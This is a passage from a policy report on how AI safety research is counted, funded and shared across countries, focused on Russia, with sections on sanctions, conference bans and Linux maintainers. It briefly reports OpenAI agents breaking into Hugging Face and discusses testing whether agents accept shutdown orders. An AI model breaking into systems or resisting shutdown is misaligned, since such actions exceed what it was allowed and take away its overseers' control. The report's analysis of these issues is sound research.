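| How image transformations affect adversarial attacks | no | yes | yes |
| Detecting when a text classifier is probably wrong | no | yes | yes |
| Optimisation using noisy measurements | no | no | yes |
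| A faster method for one type of saddle-point problem | no | no | yes |
| An optimal algorithm for minimax problems | no | no | yes |
| Separating people from the background in video | no | no | yes |
| Extracting facts from text in several languages | no | no | yes |
| **Total** | **0** | **4** | **9** |

The three optimisation papers are the hardest to place. A minimax problem, which is closely related to a saddle-point problem, has the form

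min over *x* of max over *y* of *f*(*x*, *y*)

One player chooses *x* to make *f* small, and an opponent chooses *y* to make it large. If *x* stands for a model's parameters, *y* for an attacker's changes and *f* for the model's error, solving the problem means training the model to have the smallest possible error under the worst attack. This is why the overview lists the papers under defences. The noise in the paper on noisy measurements likewise stands for an attacker's interference.

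However, the theorems are about how many steps an algorithm needs, and they hold whatever *x* and *y* represent. ETO requires a direct connection to safety. It says, for example, that a new variant of gradient descent, the standard method for training models, probably doesn't qualify. Accepting the overview's reasoning for all three papers would raise the middle total from 4 to 7.

The last two papers are in the overview because the centre needed good models to demonstrate its methods on. That is a sensible use of them, but most people would hesitate to count a better way of cutting people out of a video as safety research.

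Language makes much less difference here, because only the paper on image transformations has a Russian title in the overview's list of references. If its database record has no English title or abstract, the middle total falls from 4 to 3. Language would matter more in a random sample of Russian research, since the centre chose these nine papers and most appeared at international conferences.

If the middle definition's share of four in nine held for all 548 publications on Math-Net.Ru, about 240 would be about safety. That estimate is probably too high, because an overview of trusted AI would cite the most relevant work.

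### The narrow literature is small in English too

The centre's total of zero under the narrow definition may not mean that it neglects a subject researchers elsewhere study intensively, because the English-language record is also limited. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and 2,182 met their definition. The annual share rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. Most of these papers were about interpretability, attacks on language models, or alignment training. Only 28, spread over six years, were mainly about control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks.

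*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) reports a similar result for three machine-learning conferences. It counts 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026, or 4.2% of all accepted papers. Both totals are far below the roughly 56,000 articles that ETO's percentages imply, partly because ETO covers many more journals and conferences and partly because it classifies much more work as safety research.

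Conference papers also miss much of the narrow literature. Juric, Sandic and Brcic noted in an early bibliometric study, *AI safety* (2020), that considerable work appeared only on blogs and that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its research. ETO would not include an essay on loss of control posted to an online forum, whether it was Russian or American.

In the same study, Juric and colleagues adjusted their searches until about 90% of the results were relevant. They left out the whole subject of verifiability because they couldn't find a query that worked for it. Formal verification and software testing are close to what ISP RAS does, so a method like this would have excluded some of the work most typical of Russia.

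### Languages under study

Another way to look for a gap is to check which languages safety researchers study. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 papers on language model safety from 2020 to 2024. They collected every abstract containing "safe" or "safety" from Association for Computational Linguistics conferences and workshops, which they expected to be more linguistically diverse than the main machine-learning conferences. They then read the papers, discarded the 28% that weren't about language model safety, and recorded the languages each remaining paper covered.

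Researchers studied English nearly ten times as often as Chinese, which came second. English-only papers outnumbered all the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024, although work on other languages also grew. Most other languages appeared mainly in papers that compared many languages. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in a single paper that covered about 30. Researchers left the language unnamed in half of the English-only papers but named it in every paper on another language.

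This is good evidence that users of other languages get less attention. Yong and colleagues reproduce test results in which an early version of ChatGPT scored 99.0 for harmlessness in English, 87.5 in Russian and 79.0 in Japanese. Newer models may do better, but of 24 leading models with published developer reports, only 5 had reports that described safety training and red teaming in several languages.

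The count by Yong and colleagues is weak evidence about who does the research. It classifies papers by the language studied, so a paper by a Beijing team that tests a model in English counts as English. The conferences it covers publish in English, so it leaves out Russian articles in Russian journals. ETO shows where researchers' organisations are, but neither source measures how much safety research people write in Russian, Chinese or Japanese.

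### What a fair count would require

A fair count would start with separate totals for accidents, attacks on a model, misuse and loss of control. With a single total for "AI safety", countries that define the subject more broadly appear to publish more on it. In the sorting example, either none or all of the centre's papers counted, depending on the definition.

The searches would have to use each community's own terms, such as доверенный ИИ ("trusted AI") and состязательные атаки ("adversarial attacks") in Russian, and 对齐 ("alignment") and 安全 ("safety" or "security") in Chinese. People who know the field in each language should then read a sample of the results, because a search for *bezopasnost* (Russian for "safety" or "security") can return both papers about protecting AI systems and papers about using AI to protect something else, such as a bank.

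The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) publishes its labels for OpenAlex, a free database of research. ETO's *Documentation* for these labels explains that each record shows the language of the title and abstract wherever software could identify it reliably. The safety label is blank if neither is in English. ETO considers translating its whole collection too expensive, but translating a sample would be enough for a first estimate of the safety research that the label misses.

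Suppose two Russian-speaking specialists read 1,000 documents chosen at random from the 8,066 that Lavrik found for 2023, and 40 meet the definition. That is 4%, with a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, so the year's total would be between about 230 and 420. The specialists could also record how many of the 40 had an English abstract and how many ETO's classifier had found. Those counts would show whether more of the work is missed because of its language or because of its vocabulary, which nobody yet knows.

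International co-authorship also needs a consistent rule. Under ETO's method, an article by one author in Moscow and nine in California adds as much to Russia's total as an article written entirely in Moscow. Crediting each country in proportion to its share of the authors would avoid this. The same quality standard should apply to every country, so that student essays don't inflate one country's total while another's includes only papers from leading conferences.

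Authors and conference organisers could make it clearer which languages papers study. Yong and colleagues point out that authors can already list the languages they studied when they submit papers to these conferences, but the organisers keep that field private. Publishing it would take almost no effort. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that model developers be similarly open about which languages their safety measures cover.

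Even a perfect count of papers would leave out much of what these communities produce. The Moscow centre's corrections to PyTorch, a German carmaker's safety case and a Japanese guideline for factory owners may each prevent more accidents than a typical conference paper. Researchers would have to search code repositories, standards catalogues and company records to include such work, and many company records are confidential.

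## Who pays for the research and what the money buys

The Russian government committed about 10 billion roubles to AI research centres in two of its three funding rounds, those of 2021 and 2025. That is about $140 million at 71 roubles to the dollar, roughly the rate in both October 2021 and April 2026. Officials describe much of the work as "trustworthy" AI. Whether they are paying for AI safety depends on which harms the term covers, as it did when counting papers.

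### Three rounds of competitions

Skoltech's *Russian government announces competitive selection of AI research centers* (2021) describes the rules of the first round, announced in July 2021. Every applicant needed an industrial partner to choose the centre's focus and pay for that part of the research. The economic development ministry wanted software or equipment close to practical use. The 14 eligible areas included cybersecurity, ethics, and tools for analysing and verifying AI systems, so a safety proposal could compete if a company wanted the result.

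RUSSOFT's *Six AI Research Centers in Russia Chosen for Grants of $14 Million* (2021) reports that 36 organisations applied and six won grants of up to 1 billion roubles each through 2024. The winners were ISP RAS, Skoltech, HSE University, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), Innopolis University in Tatarstan and ITMO University in St Petersburg. The state provided 5.4 billion roubles and expected about 1.6 billion from other sources. According to ITMO, the minister said in 2023 that the centres had already raised 2.5 billion roubles privately. The 26 partners included Kaspersky, which had reason to want better security, and Gazprom Neft, which got a pilot version of modelling software meant to make drilling cheaper.

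The second round, in 2023, paid for six centres that each served a sector of the economy. The non-profit Digital Economy described the plan in *Представлена концепция отбора исследовательских центров в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2023) ("Concept for selecting AI research centres presented"). The planners wanted to correct the first centres' focus on fundamental research. This complaint is odd, because the 2021 rules had asked for nearly finished products. The planners also barred the first six winners from competing.

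Cybersecurity was one of nine sectors under consideration. A later summary in slides from SAPFIR (2026), the state-backed agency that manages the third round, lists industry, urban development, healthcare, transport and logistics, but not cybersecurity.

The planners also credited the first centres with keeping specialists in Russia. By their count, fewer than 1% of the centres' staff left in 2022, the year of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. If that figure is accurate, the grants served a high priority for the government, whether or not they improved AI safety.

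In 2025 the third round returned to fundamental research. According to Skoltech (2025), each of seven winners was to receive about 676 million roubles (301 million for 2025 and 375 million for 2026), and industrial partners had to cover at least 30% of the budget every year. ITMO reports that its partners, including Sberbank and the oil company Tatneft, added 340 million roubles, which is about a third of its combined budget.

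HSE's *AI Research Centre* shows that all six winners from 2021 won again, along with Moscow State University. There were only 19 applications this time. The same institutes may have won because they were the strongest, but a group with a different idea of safety would have had to displace one of them and find a company to share the cost.

### What the targets reward

The government judges its federal AI project partly by publications. In *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения* ("In 2024, publications on AI exceeded the control values"), the science ministry reported 165 articles in journals in the top quarter of their field, against a target of 90. Russia's h-index for AI was 78 against a target of 56, which means that 78 papers had at least 78 citations each.

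The choice of database can make a success look larger. The target for 2023 was 60 articles, and the ministry's report for that year gives 77 in Web of Science and 137 in Scopus, two commercial databases. Output was therefore 28% above the target by the Web of Science count and 128% above it by the Scopus count.

President Putin has also set a target of at least 450 papers at top-rated international conferences by 2030. Researchers may struggle to meet it because, according to SAPFIR, most of those conferences restrict Russian scientists.

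Under these targets, a paper on generating sharper images counts as much as one on finding backdoors, and a useful negative result counts for little. Suppose a centre spends a year testing an AI agent and concludes that a refinery shouldn't use it. The advice might prevent an explosion, but the centre would have no product to show, and the refinery might not let it publish.

### How much of the third round pays for safety?

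Seven grants of 676.3 million roubles come to 4,734 million, the 4.7 billion in the government's announcement. The share that pays for safety could be almost anything:

| What counts as safety | Assumption | Million roubles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything under the official label | All the research is about trustworthy AI | 4,734 | 100% |
| The direction "security, trust and explainability" | The centres divide the money evenly among five directions | 947 | 20% |
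| The ISP RAS centre | All its work counts and nobody else's does | 676 | 14% |
| Research on loss of control | None of the centres has a substantial project on it | close to 0 | close to 0% |

The 100% row is based on SAPFIR director Tatyana Soyuznova's description of the whole round as research in "strong, trustworthy, multi-agent AI", and isn't a serious estimate. Skoltech is using its grant to build a library of AI agents for engineering work such as producing and checking technical drawings. Some of that work concerns reliability, including research on reducing hallucinations, but the main purpose is to speed up engineering.

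The 20% row uses SAPFIR's list of directions for the round:

- architectures, algorithms, optimisation and mathematics;
- foundation and generative models;
- безопасность (safety or security), trust and explainability;
- управление (control or management), decision-making and agents;
- elements of "strong" AI.

An even split is only a convenient guess, because no published budget divides the grants this way. It would give "elements of strong AI" the same 947 million roubles as safety, so the round would spend as much on creating the technology people worry about losing control of as on making AI trustworthy. English readers could also easily misread управление in the fourth direction as "AI control", which in English means research on stopping a model from subverting its supervisors. Here the word is closer to running a factory or a transport network, and HSE translates it as "management".

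Some security work also falls outside the safety direction. For example, a longer list of research directions from HSE (2025) puts data protection under "Data for AI".

The figure in the 14% row is probably too low, because HSE also lists a safety direction, which it describes as protecting AI models from attacks and manipulation. If ISP RAS spends its whole grant on safety, HSE spends a quarter because it lists four directions, and the other five centres spend a tenth each, the total is 676 + 169 + 338 = 1,183 million roubles, or 25%. The tenth is a guess, but doubling it would raise the result only to 32%.

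Skoltech, ITMO and HSE don't mention loss of control when they describe their programmes. A small project on it could still exist. Ten researchers, at an assumed 5 million roubles each per year, would cost 100 million roubles over two years, about 2% of the funding round.

Money labelled "trust" or "security" pays for AI safety work in Russia, mostly on reliability and protection against attacks. This work probably receives between a seventh and a third of the third round's funding. Very little of the money seems to go toward keeping advanced systems under human control.

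### What the Academy asked for

In November 2021 the Presidium of the Russian Academy of Sciences wanted more money specifically for research on AI and information security. Its resolution gave one of the Academy's divisions until 1 March 2022 to draft three requests:

- to the science ministry, for at least five new laboratories at research institutes;
- to the economic development ministry, for at least three centres at regional institutes or universities;
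- to the Russian Science Foundation, the state's main grant-giving body, for a programme supporting at least ten projects a year by small research groups.

The deadline fell five days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. No public record appears to show whether the Academy sent the requests or what answers it received.

Some later funding resembles the request for five laboratories. Avetisyan mentions one laboratory for young researchers at ISP RAS, which works on federated learning with support from the science ministry, though he doesn't connect it with the request. The economic development ministry paid for six more centres in 2023, but they focus on sectors of the economy rather than security.

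The third request was the cheapest. The Russian Science Foundation spent 38.2 billion roubles on 8,800 projects, or about 4.3 million each, according to its *Информация о деятельности Фонда в 2025 году* ("Information on the Foundation's activities in 2025"). Ten projects at that average would cost 43 million roubles, roughly 0.1% of the total. The foundation could easily have afforded them in a typical year, so if it refused, lack of money was probably not the reason.

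Larger grants have gone to related work. In 2025 the foundation supported 26 "world-class" laboratories across all sciences, including two relevant ones. Ivan Tyukin of Skoltech received 108 million roubles (about $1.5 million) for a laboratory of reliable, adaptive and trustworthy AI. Skoltech (2025) says the team will study explainability, factual accuracy and resistance to disturbances in data and models, with AIRI as industrial partner. A team in the North Caucasus won a grant for cloud machine learning that keeps data confidential.

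The foundation also funds applied projects, in which an industrial customer helps write the specification, choose the researchers and accept the result. This works well when the customer bears the risk. A power company, for instance, will want to know whether software could damage its turbines, but it has less reason to pay for research on dangers that would mostly affect other people.

### Private money at Moscow State University

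The metals billionaire Oleg Deripaska is the most visible private donor to Russian AI research. T-invariant's *"Sovereign" AI on Chinese Chips* (2026) describes how his three foundations divide their work at Moscow State University. Most of his AI money there goes through Intellect, while Volnoe Delo supports the AI faculty that the university launched in April 2026 and Basis supports physics.

The state-owned bank VTB pays for an annual AI forum and prizes that the university's AI institute organises. Katerina Tikhonova, whom T-invariant identifies as Putin's daughter, directs the institute.

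T-invariant, which is openly critical of the Kremlin, gives no totals for these donations. The university's rector named medicine, genetics and computer vision as early priorities for the new faculty, and its deputy head for research wants a collection of robots, including robot dogs and drones. A safety researcher could work there, but nothing in these plans suggests that the donors asked for one.

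AI safety research is also a narrow cause for private donors. A wealthy Russian can support a prestigious university without choosing between theories of AI risk. The crowdfunding campaign for *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* raised money from people who cared about Yudkowsky's ideas, but the money paid for books rather than researchers' salaries.

### State money in China, France, Japan and South Korea

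There is no reliable total for AI safety spending in China. The state supports the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the testers at CAICT, but neither spends its whole budget on safety. Companies also have to pay for the tests, filters and refusal training that the content rules require. Grants databases won't record this spending, although it may be larger than all the funding Chinese universities receive for safety research.

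In 2023 Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University joined foreign colleagues in urging companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Russia's third round, at an estimated 25%, would fall short of that minimum, and most governments would probably spend a smaller share. But as the Russian figures show, a ministry can meet a fixed minimum by relabeling projects.

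CAICT's medium-to-low ranking of loss of control doesn't set research budgets, but it gives officials little reason to fund the subject.

The budgets of the state institutes in France, Japan and South Korea are hard to compare because each institute is either part of a larger body or made up of larger bodies. Staff numbers allow a rough estimate for Japan. Its institute has 31 staff and the British one has about 200, so if employees cost the same in both countries, the Japanese budget would be around 15% of the British one.

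The British institute also funds outside research. Its Challenge Fund offered researchers worldwide up to £200,000 per project. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Governments with small institutes can benefit from this money, but their researchers have to propose work that fits British priorities.

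### Western philanthropy

Private foundations pay for much of the research on loss of control. The main table of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists thirteen of them. Its figures add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026.

The second total, $1.85 billion, overstates safety spending. The bulletin counts some money twice when one funder gives through another, and several of its figures are estimates. More than half of the total is $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, an American foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and that money is for catastrophic risks in general. Even half of the total would be about 14 times the whole Russian third round, which is $66 million over two years.

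Coefficient Giving promised more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, an American group that works on keeping AI under control. Seven Russian centres working on every kind of AI share less money than this one group, although salaries are lower in Moscow, so the same sum would support more people there.

How much leaves English-speaking countries is unknown, because Manifund doesn't break its figures down by country. Four funders have some connection with researchers elsewhere:

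| Funder | Based in | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | United States | $409 million | $1 billion | Many countries, mostly on its own initiative |
| Macroscopic | Switzerland | $30 million | Up to $100 million | No regional focus stated |
| Astralis Foundation | UK and Sweden | No annual figure | About $100 million | Asia, including China, and Europe |
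| GTR AI Safety Fund | Germany | No annual figure | About $10 million | No geographic focus |

Only Astralis concentrates on regions that are largely non-English-speaking, and its share of the 2026 total is about 5%. The share that leaves English-speaking countries may differ, since other funders make foreign grants and some of Astralis's money goes to English-speaking institutions, such as the Singapore AI Safety Hub. Similarly, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to the GTR fund in September 2026, but the foundation behind the fund has already supported Apollo Research, which is based in London. A proper estimate would require recording where each grantee works and in what language.

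Funding specifically for languages other than English has been modest. Open Philanthropy recommended about $1,766,000 for translating material on effective altruism, existential risk, rationality and related subjects. Its page, updated in April 2025, lists 15 languages, including Russian, Japanese, French, German and Korean but not Chinese. An even split would give each language about $118,000, enough to pay a good translator for a year or two. In 2025, Luminate, another foundation, committed $110,000 to AI Safety Asia for 12 months.

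These are small sums compared with the research grants, but translation is cheap, and LessWrong.ru relied on volunteers to reach its readers. The larger obstacle may be finding people who can judge proposals in another language and political system. Coefficient Giving was hiring grantmakers with a China background in May 2026, according to a job notice in ChinaTalk.

### How funders shape the questions

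How a research proposal is judged depends heavily on who reads it, as two imaginary examples show. In the first, a team wants to find dangerous bugs in PyTorch. In the second, it wants to run an AI agent in a factory for a month and test whether the agent still accepts a shutdown order halfway through a task.

A Russian centre could fund the PyTorch project without difficulty, as ISP RAS has shown. It could also fund the shutdown project, but the team would first need a company willing to lend its factory and share the cost. The company would want to know whether its own agent stops, which differs from the researchers' question of why some agents don't.

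Coefficient Giving would probably prefer the shutdown project. In September 2026 it invited founders of new safety organisations to apply for from $200,000 to more than $200 million. According to Manifund, it automatically screens out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A team proposing the PyTorch work would have to explain how bugs in PyTorch could lead to a catastrophe, for instance by letting someone steal or alter a very capable model.

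In China, a chatbot company would most likely fund research that helps it pass the next compliance test. Neither proposal would help with that unless the regulator adds agents or insecure software to the test. A Japanese or French institute might turn the shutdown experiment into a guide for companies.

Researchers adapt their descriptions of their work to the funder. Someone who studies the inner workings of models can call the work "explainability" in a Russian application and "interpretability for loss of control" in an American one, so the label on a grant is weak evidence of what its recipient does.

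Philanthropic funders have their own conflict of interest. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that Redwood helped investigate OpenAI's agents after they broke into Hugging Face, and that future donations to safety research may come from people who own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. If those shares fell, there would be less money for outside scrutiny. Donors who owe their wealth to AI companies might also prefer research that makes AI safer to sell over research that supports stopping AI development.

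Some funders have taken precautions against conflicts of interest. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient Giving says that by default it keeps no stake in the AI companies it invests in and donates the shares to a malaria charity. Such conflicts are harder for Russian centres to manage because their partners are often the companies that will use the product.

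### What keeps foreign money out

Sanctions are the most direct obstacle for an American foundation that wants to fund work in Russia. In August 2022 the United States put Skoltech, MIPT and the Skolkovo Foundation, which hosts SAPFIR, on its sanctions list. Americans generally need a government licence to give money to anyone on that list. Funding a small teaching group outside these institutes might be legal, but getting the money to it might still be hard because sanctions also cover Russia's largest banks.

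Russian law discourages people from accepting foreign money. Since 2015 the authorities have been able to ban a foreign organisation as "undesirable", after which Russians who take part in its work risk prosecution. The justice ministry can also name people "foreign agents" if they receive foreign support and engage in activities it considers political. A grant to teach mathematics is probably safe, but one to argue for international limits on AI could easily look political.

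The rules have also hurt Russian donors. The Dynasty Foundation, which the telecoms entrepreneur Dmitry Zimin created to support science, closed in 2015 after the ministry labelled it a foreign agent. Zimin was Russian, but he kept the foundation's money abroad. His experience may help explain why later donors have stayed close to state universities.

Officials recognize some of the drawbacks. In its 2026 slides, SAPFIR complains that proposals for a 70-day approval process before foreigners can take part in Russian AI research, and similar initiatives, slow the work down. The proposals apply to people rather than donations, but a foreign funder sending a co-investigator or reviewer would face the same delay.

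China is more open to foreign non-profits, but it sets conditions. Since 2017 they have had to either register an office with the police, with an approved Chinese body as sponsor, or find a Chinese partner to file paperwork for each temporary activity. Universities can cooperate under separate rules, so a joint research project may be easier to arrange than a grant to a new independent group. This favours established institutions, which are also the most likely to have state funding already.

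Some American safety funding is closed even to researchers in countries that aren't under sanctions, such as Japan and France. Mercor, an American company with a $5 million safety fund, accepts applicants only from the United States and Britain. AI Forge, an American government programme on interpretability and control, is open only to American universities.

Foreign funders can help without sending money to a Russian institute by paying for translations, free courses and open-source tools, or by supporting researchers who have moved to countries such as Serbia. But a researcher who stays in Moscow to study loss of control of AI still needs a salary, most likely from a state institute or a company that wants a product.

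## Exchange of papers, software and researchers

Safety research can cross some borders that money can't. A Russian engineer can email a software fix to California, and the recipient can test it without trusting the sender. In slides from May 2026, however, SAPFIR, the agency that manages Russia's AI research centres, listed four obstacles to Russian research:

- most top conferences restrict Russian scientists;
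- Russia has no AI chips of its own and struggles to import them;
- foreigners need a 70-day approval to take part in Russian AI research;
- there are proposals for compulsory certification of every AI model.

SAPFIR hopes that international cooperation will make up for such problems, although the approval rule and the certification proposal are Russia's own doing.

US export rules support the complaint about chips, at least for one institute. According to Free Russia Foundation's *Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology*, suppliers need a licence to send Skoltech anything those rules cover, and American policy is to refuse the licence. Nobody outside Russia knows how many chips arrive through other countries. A shortage also affects some safety research more than the rest, because testing large models for deception takes a lot of computing power, while proving a theorem about image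 classifiers takes almost none.

SAPFIR's slides appear to be the only public evidence of a plan to certify every model. Neither the AI law of July 2026 nor the draft concept of trust provides for certification that broad.

### What the conferences allow

Whether a Russian researcher can publish at a top conference depends mostly on their employer. Skoltech and MIPT, for example, are on the US Treasury's list of blocked organisations, which restricts dealings of every kind. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts only exports to the organisations on it.

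NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, mixed up these restrictions in 2026. On 23 March its California-based foundation published a handbook saying it couldn't provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The handbook linked to a database that also covered the Entity List, WIRED reported in *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* (2026).

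Chinese organisations reacted within days. The China Computer Federation called for a boycott. The China Association for Science and Technology accused NeurIPS of politicising academic affairs, according to Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026). The association also said it would stop funding Chinese scholars to attend the conference and stop counting NeurIPS papers in its evaluations, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026).

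On 27 March NeurIPS apologised, blaming a miscommunication with its lawyers and saying that the corrected policy matched its own past practice and that of bodies such as IEEE, the engineers' association (NeurIPS, 2026). Baptista, reporting for Reuters that day, confirmed that the withdrawn rule had gone further than earlier ones. By late November the handbook's eligibility section contained only a reference to US State Department guidelines, so authors had to work out for themselves whether they qualified.

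The correction helped companies such as Huawei, which is on the Entity List but hasn't been blocked by the Treasury, though not Skoltech or MIPT. China also had far more leverage, because its researchers write a large share of the conference's papers. A Russian boycott would have gone largely unnoticed and made the government's target for conference papers even harder to reach. SAPFIR wants new venues instead, and gives ICOMP, a conference on computational optimisation, as an example of how hard they are to create.

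ICLR, another leading conference, reportedly rejected a paper it had already accepted for an oral presentation, after the organisers noticed that the authors had named a sanctioned Russian AI institute as the place where they did the work. This account comes from Machine Heart's *ICLR Retracts Oral Acceptance Over Sanctions*, which relies on a social-media post, so some details may be wrong.

Publishers and engineering societies have quite different rules. Under *Trade sanctions*, the publisher Elsevier lets employees of a blocked organisation publish in a personal capacity. IEEE lets people from organisations on the Entity List submit papers but keeps them out of private technical discussions. *Conflict in Ukraine*, a policy for one event run by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), bars delegates from Russia and Belarus, as well as any paper with even one author at an institution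 in either country.

Publishing in a personal capacity helps the researcher more than the research centre. Russian centres have to meet publication targets, and a paper that doesn't name the centre may not count towards them.

Russians at other institutions still appear at the top conferences. The technology company Yandex had five papers at NeurIPS in 2025 and six at ICLR in 2026, according to Yandex Research's *Papers accepted to NeurIPS 2025* and *Papers accepted to ICLR 2026*. RTU MIREA, a state university in Moscow, sent a professor to NeurIPS in Mexico City (RTU MIREA, 2025). HSE University's *HSE FCS Researchers Showcase AI and Bioinformatics Breakthroughs at ICLR 2026* (2026) describes a group that travelled to Rio de Janeiro. SAPFIR is right that restrictions exist, but they exclude particular institutions much more than Russians in general.

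Conference organisers may also have more freedom under sanctions rules than they use. In 2003 the US Treasury ruled that American journals couldn't correct the grammar of manuscripts from embargoed countries. Miller's *US reverses journal embargo* reports that in April 2004 the Treasury decided that IEEE could do so. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026), Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, suggested that NeurIPS should at least tell researchers whether it had asked for an exemption.

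### Approval by the security service

The 70-day approval was already law by May 2026, though SAPFIR calls it an "initiative". *Федеральный закон от 24.06.2025 N 159-ФЗ* (2025) ("Federal law of 24 June 2025, No. 159-FZ") requires scientists to get the security authorities' consent before foreigners join research in certain fields. The requirement also covers Russian organisations with foreign founders. It has applied to institutes and universities doing state-funded assignments since 1 April 2026 and extends to everyone else on 1 September 2028.

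A government decree of November 2025 gives the decision to the Federal Security Service (FSB). The science ministry has five days to forward an application and the FSB has 60 days to consider it, according to Charter97 (2025). Russian Life's *Research under Surveillance* (2025) gives the overall limit as 70 days and adds that refused applicants must start again. A team applying to add a foreign specialist ten weeks before a conference deadline might therefore get its answer on the day of the deadline.

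How much AI research needs approval depends on a list of fields that the government had not yet published in December 2025. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2025), in *Scientific Activities Involving Foreign Counterparties Will Be Subject to Coordination*, expected the list to cover areas critical to national security and economic development. Its absence may explain why SAPFIR still wrote of an initiative. Mikhail Ignatyev, a co-founder of T-invariant, reads the rules more broadly and told the outlet Takie Dela that any publication in a foreign journal would have to go through the FSB. The law's text covers planned research with foreign participants, so a paper written entirely in Moscow shouldn't need this approval, although other controls may apply.

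The bill's explanatory note said the rule would strengthen control over sending research results abroad, according to the Odessa Journal. The Barents Observer reported that the Russian Academy of Sciences and the Kurchatov Institute, a nuclear research centre, supported it. The defence ministry and the police and security agencies then had their own projects exempted, which left the FSB with civilian research, according to The New Times' *Today, the law on FSB control over science, education, and technologies* (2025). Security agencies already monitor scientists who do classified work, which helps explain the exemptions.

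For an individual scientist, prosecution may be a bigger worry than delay. In May 2024 a court sentenced the 77-year-old physicist Anatoly Maslov to 14 years for allegedly passing classified research to foreigners. Valeria Vetoshkina, who works with the human rights project OVD-Info, points out that defence lawyers could previously argue that official commissions had approved a project. That argument is now weaker if the scientist lacks explicit permission.

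Institutes also have to check manuscripts for technology with military uses. In November 2026 Android Technology, a Russian robot maker, applied to add a program for this to the state's register of domestic software. The program compares papers, dissertations and reports with export control lists and advises whether the author needs an expert review from FSTEC. CNews found that it runs on AI models developed abroad, by Google and Alibaba.

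American universities have their own procedures, such as Stony Brook University's *Activities Involving Russia*, which tells researchers to consult a security office before they travel to Russia, send data there or sign an agreement with a Russian organisation. In July 2026 the Pentagon also issued a list of 130 foreign institutions, 33 of them Russian, including HSE, Skoltech and Moscow State University. It advised Americans to use extreme caution before cooperating or sharing data with them, but gave no reasons for the individual listings, according to RFE/RL's *Пентагон признал 33 российских вуза и НИИ угрозой нацбезопасности США* (2026) ("The Pentagon has declared 33 Russian universities and institutes a threat to US national security").

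### Joint papers before and after 2022

Nobody appears to have published a count of AI safety papers co-written by Russian and Western researchers, so the war's effect on joint work is unknown. Conference records are a poor substitute. HSE University's *17 Articles by Researchers of HSE Faculty of Computer Science Accepted* (2022) reports 17 papers at NeurIPS in 2022, and *'Every Article on NeurIPS Is Considered a Significant Result'* (2023) reports 12 a year later. The drop could easily be chance, and the totals cover all machine learning papers, whether or not they had foreign co-authors.

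Some joint work continues. Dan Alistarh of the Institute of Science and Technology Austria co-wrote one of Yandex's 2025 NeurIPS papers, which is about making language models answer faster.

Data on the United States and China are better. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use publication records to show that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American safety researchers, and has stayed ahead. Most American safety papers have no foreign authors. Political rivalry by itself evidently doesn't end joint research, although the United States hasn't blocked China's leading universities as it has blocked Skoltech and MIPT.

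A count of Russia's international co-authorship would need care because so many researchers have emigrated. Suppose a Moscow researcher who often writes with a colleague in Paris moves to Belgrade. Their next paper will count as Serbian and French, so Russian–Western cooperation will appear to fall although the two are still working together. Any papers the researcher writes with former colleagues in Moscow will count as international for the first time. Tracking individual researchers as well as their addresses would avoid both errors.

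### The Linux maintainers

Shared software raises a different problem, because contributors can gain power over code that millions of people use. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), removed about a dozen people, mostly with Russian email addresses, from the kernel's list of maintainers, who review other people's changes to particular parts of the code. He cited "various compliance requirements" and said they could return if they provided sufficient documentation.

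Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused to reverse the change. Another kernel developer, James Bottomley, later explained that nobody could be a maintainer if their employer, or an organisation that owned it, was on the Treasury's list of blocked organisations. Russia's digital ministry responded with a plan to build an alternative community with willing countries.

The removal left the Russians' earlier code in place, and anyone in Russia can still download Linux. The project mainly lost reviewers who knew particular pieces of hardware, but it reduced its legal risk and gave people at sanctioned companies less influence over the code.

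That influence can be dangerous. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years doing useful work on XZ Utils, a compression tool found in many Linux systems, and then added a backdoor, which a Microsoft engineer noticed in March 2024. Investigators haven't publicly established who Jia Tan was. Jia Tan named no employer, so a rule based on employers would probably have missed the threat. Careful review of each change protects against more attackers than sanctions lists do, but the volunteers who do it have little time.

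Some kinds of shared technical work can stay open to contributors despite sanctions. The IETF, which develops internet standards in the open, found no data suggesting that US sanctions rules had ever stopped an individual from taking part.

### Which research can rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues offer a more systematic way to decide. They ask whether cooperation on a given subject could:

1. advance dangerous AI capabilities worldwide;
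2. improve a rival's capabilities more than one's own;
3. expose sensitive information, for instance about power grids or weapons;
4. give a partner an opportunity to do harm, such as planting a backdoor.

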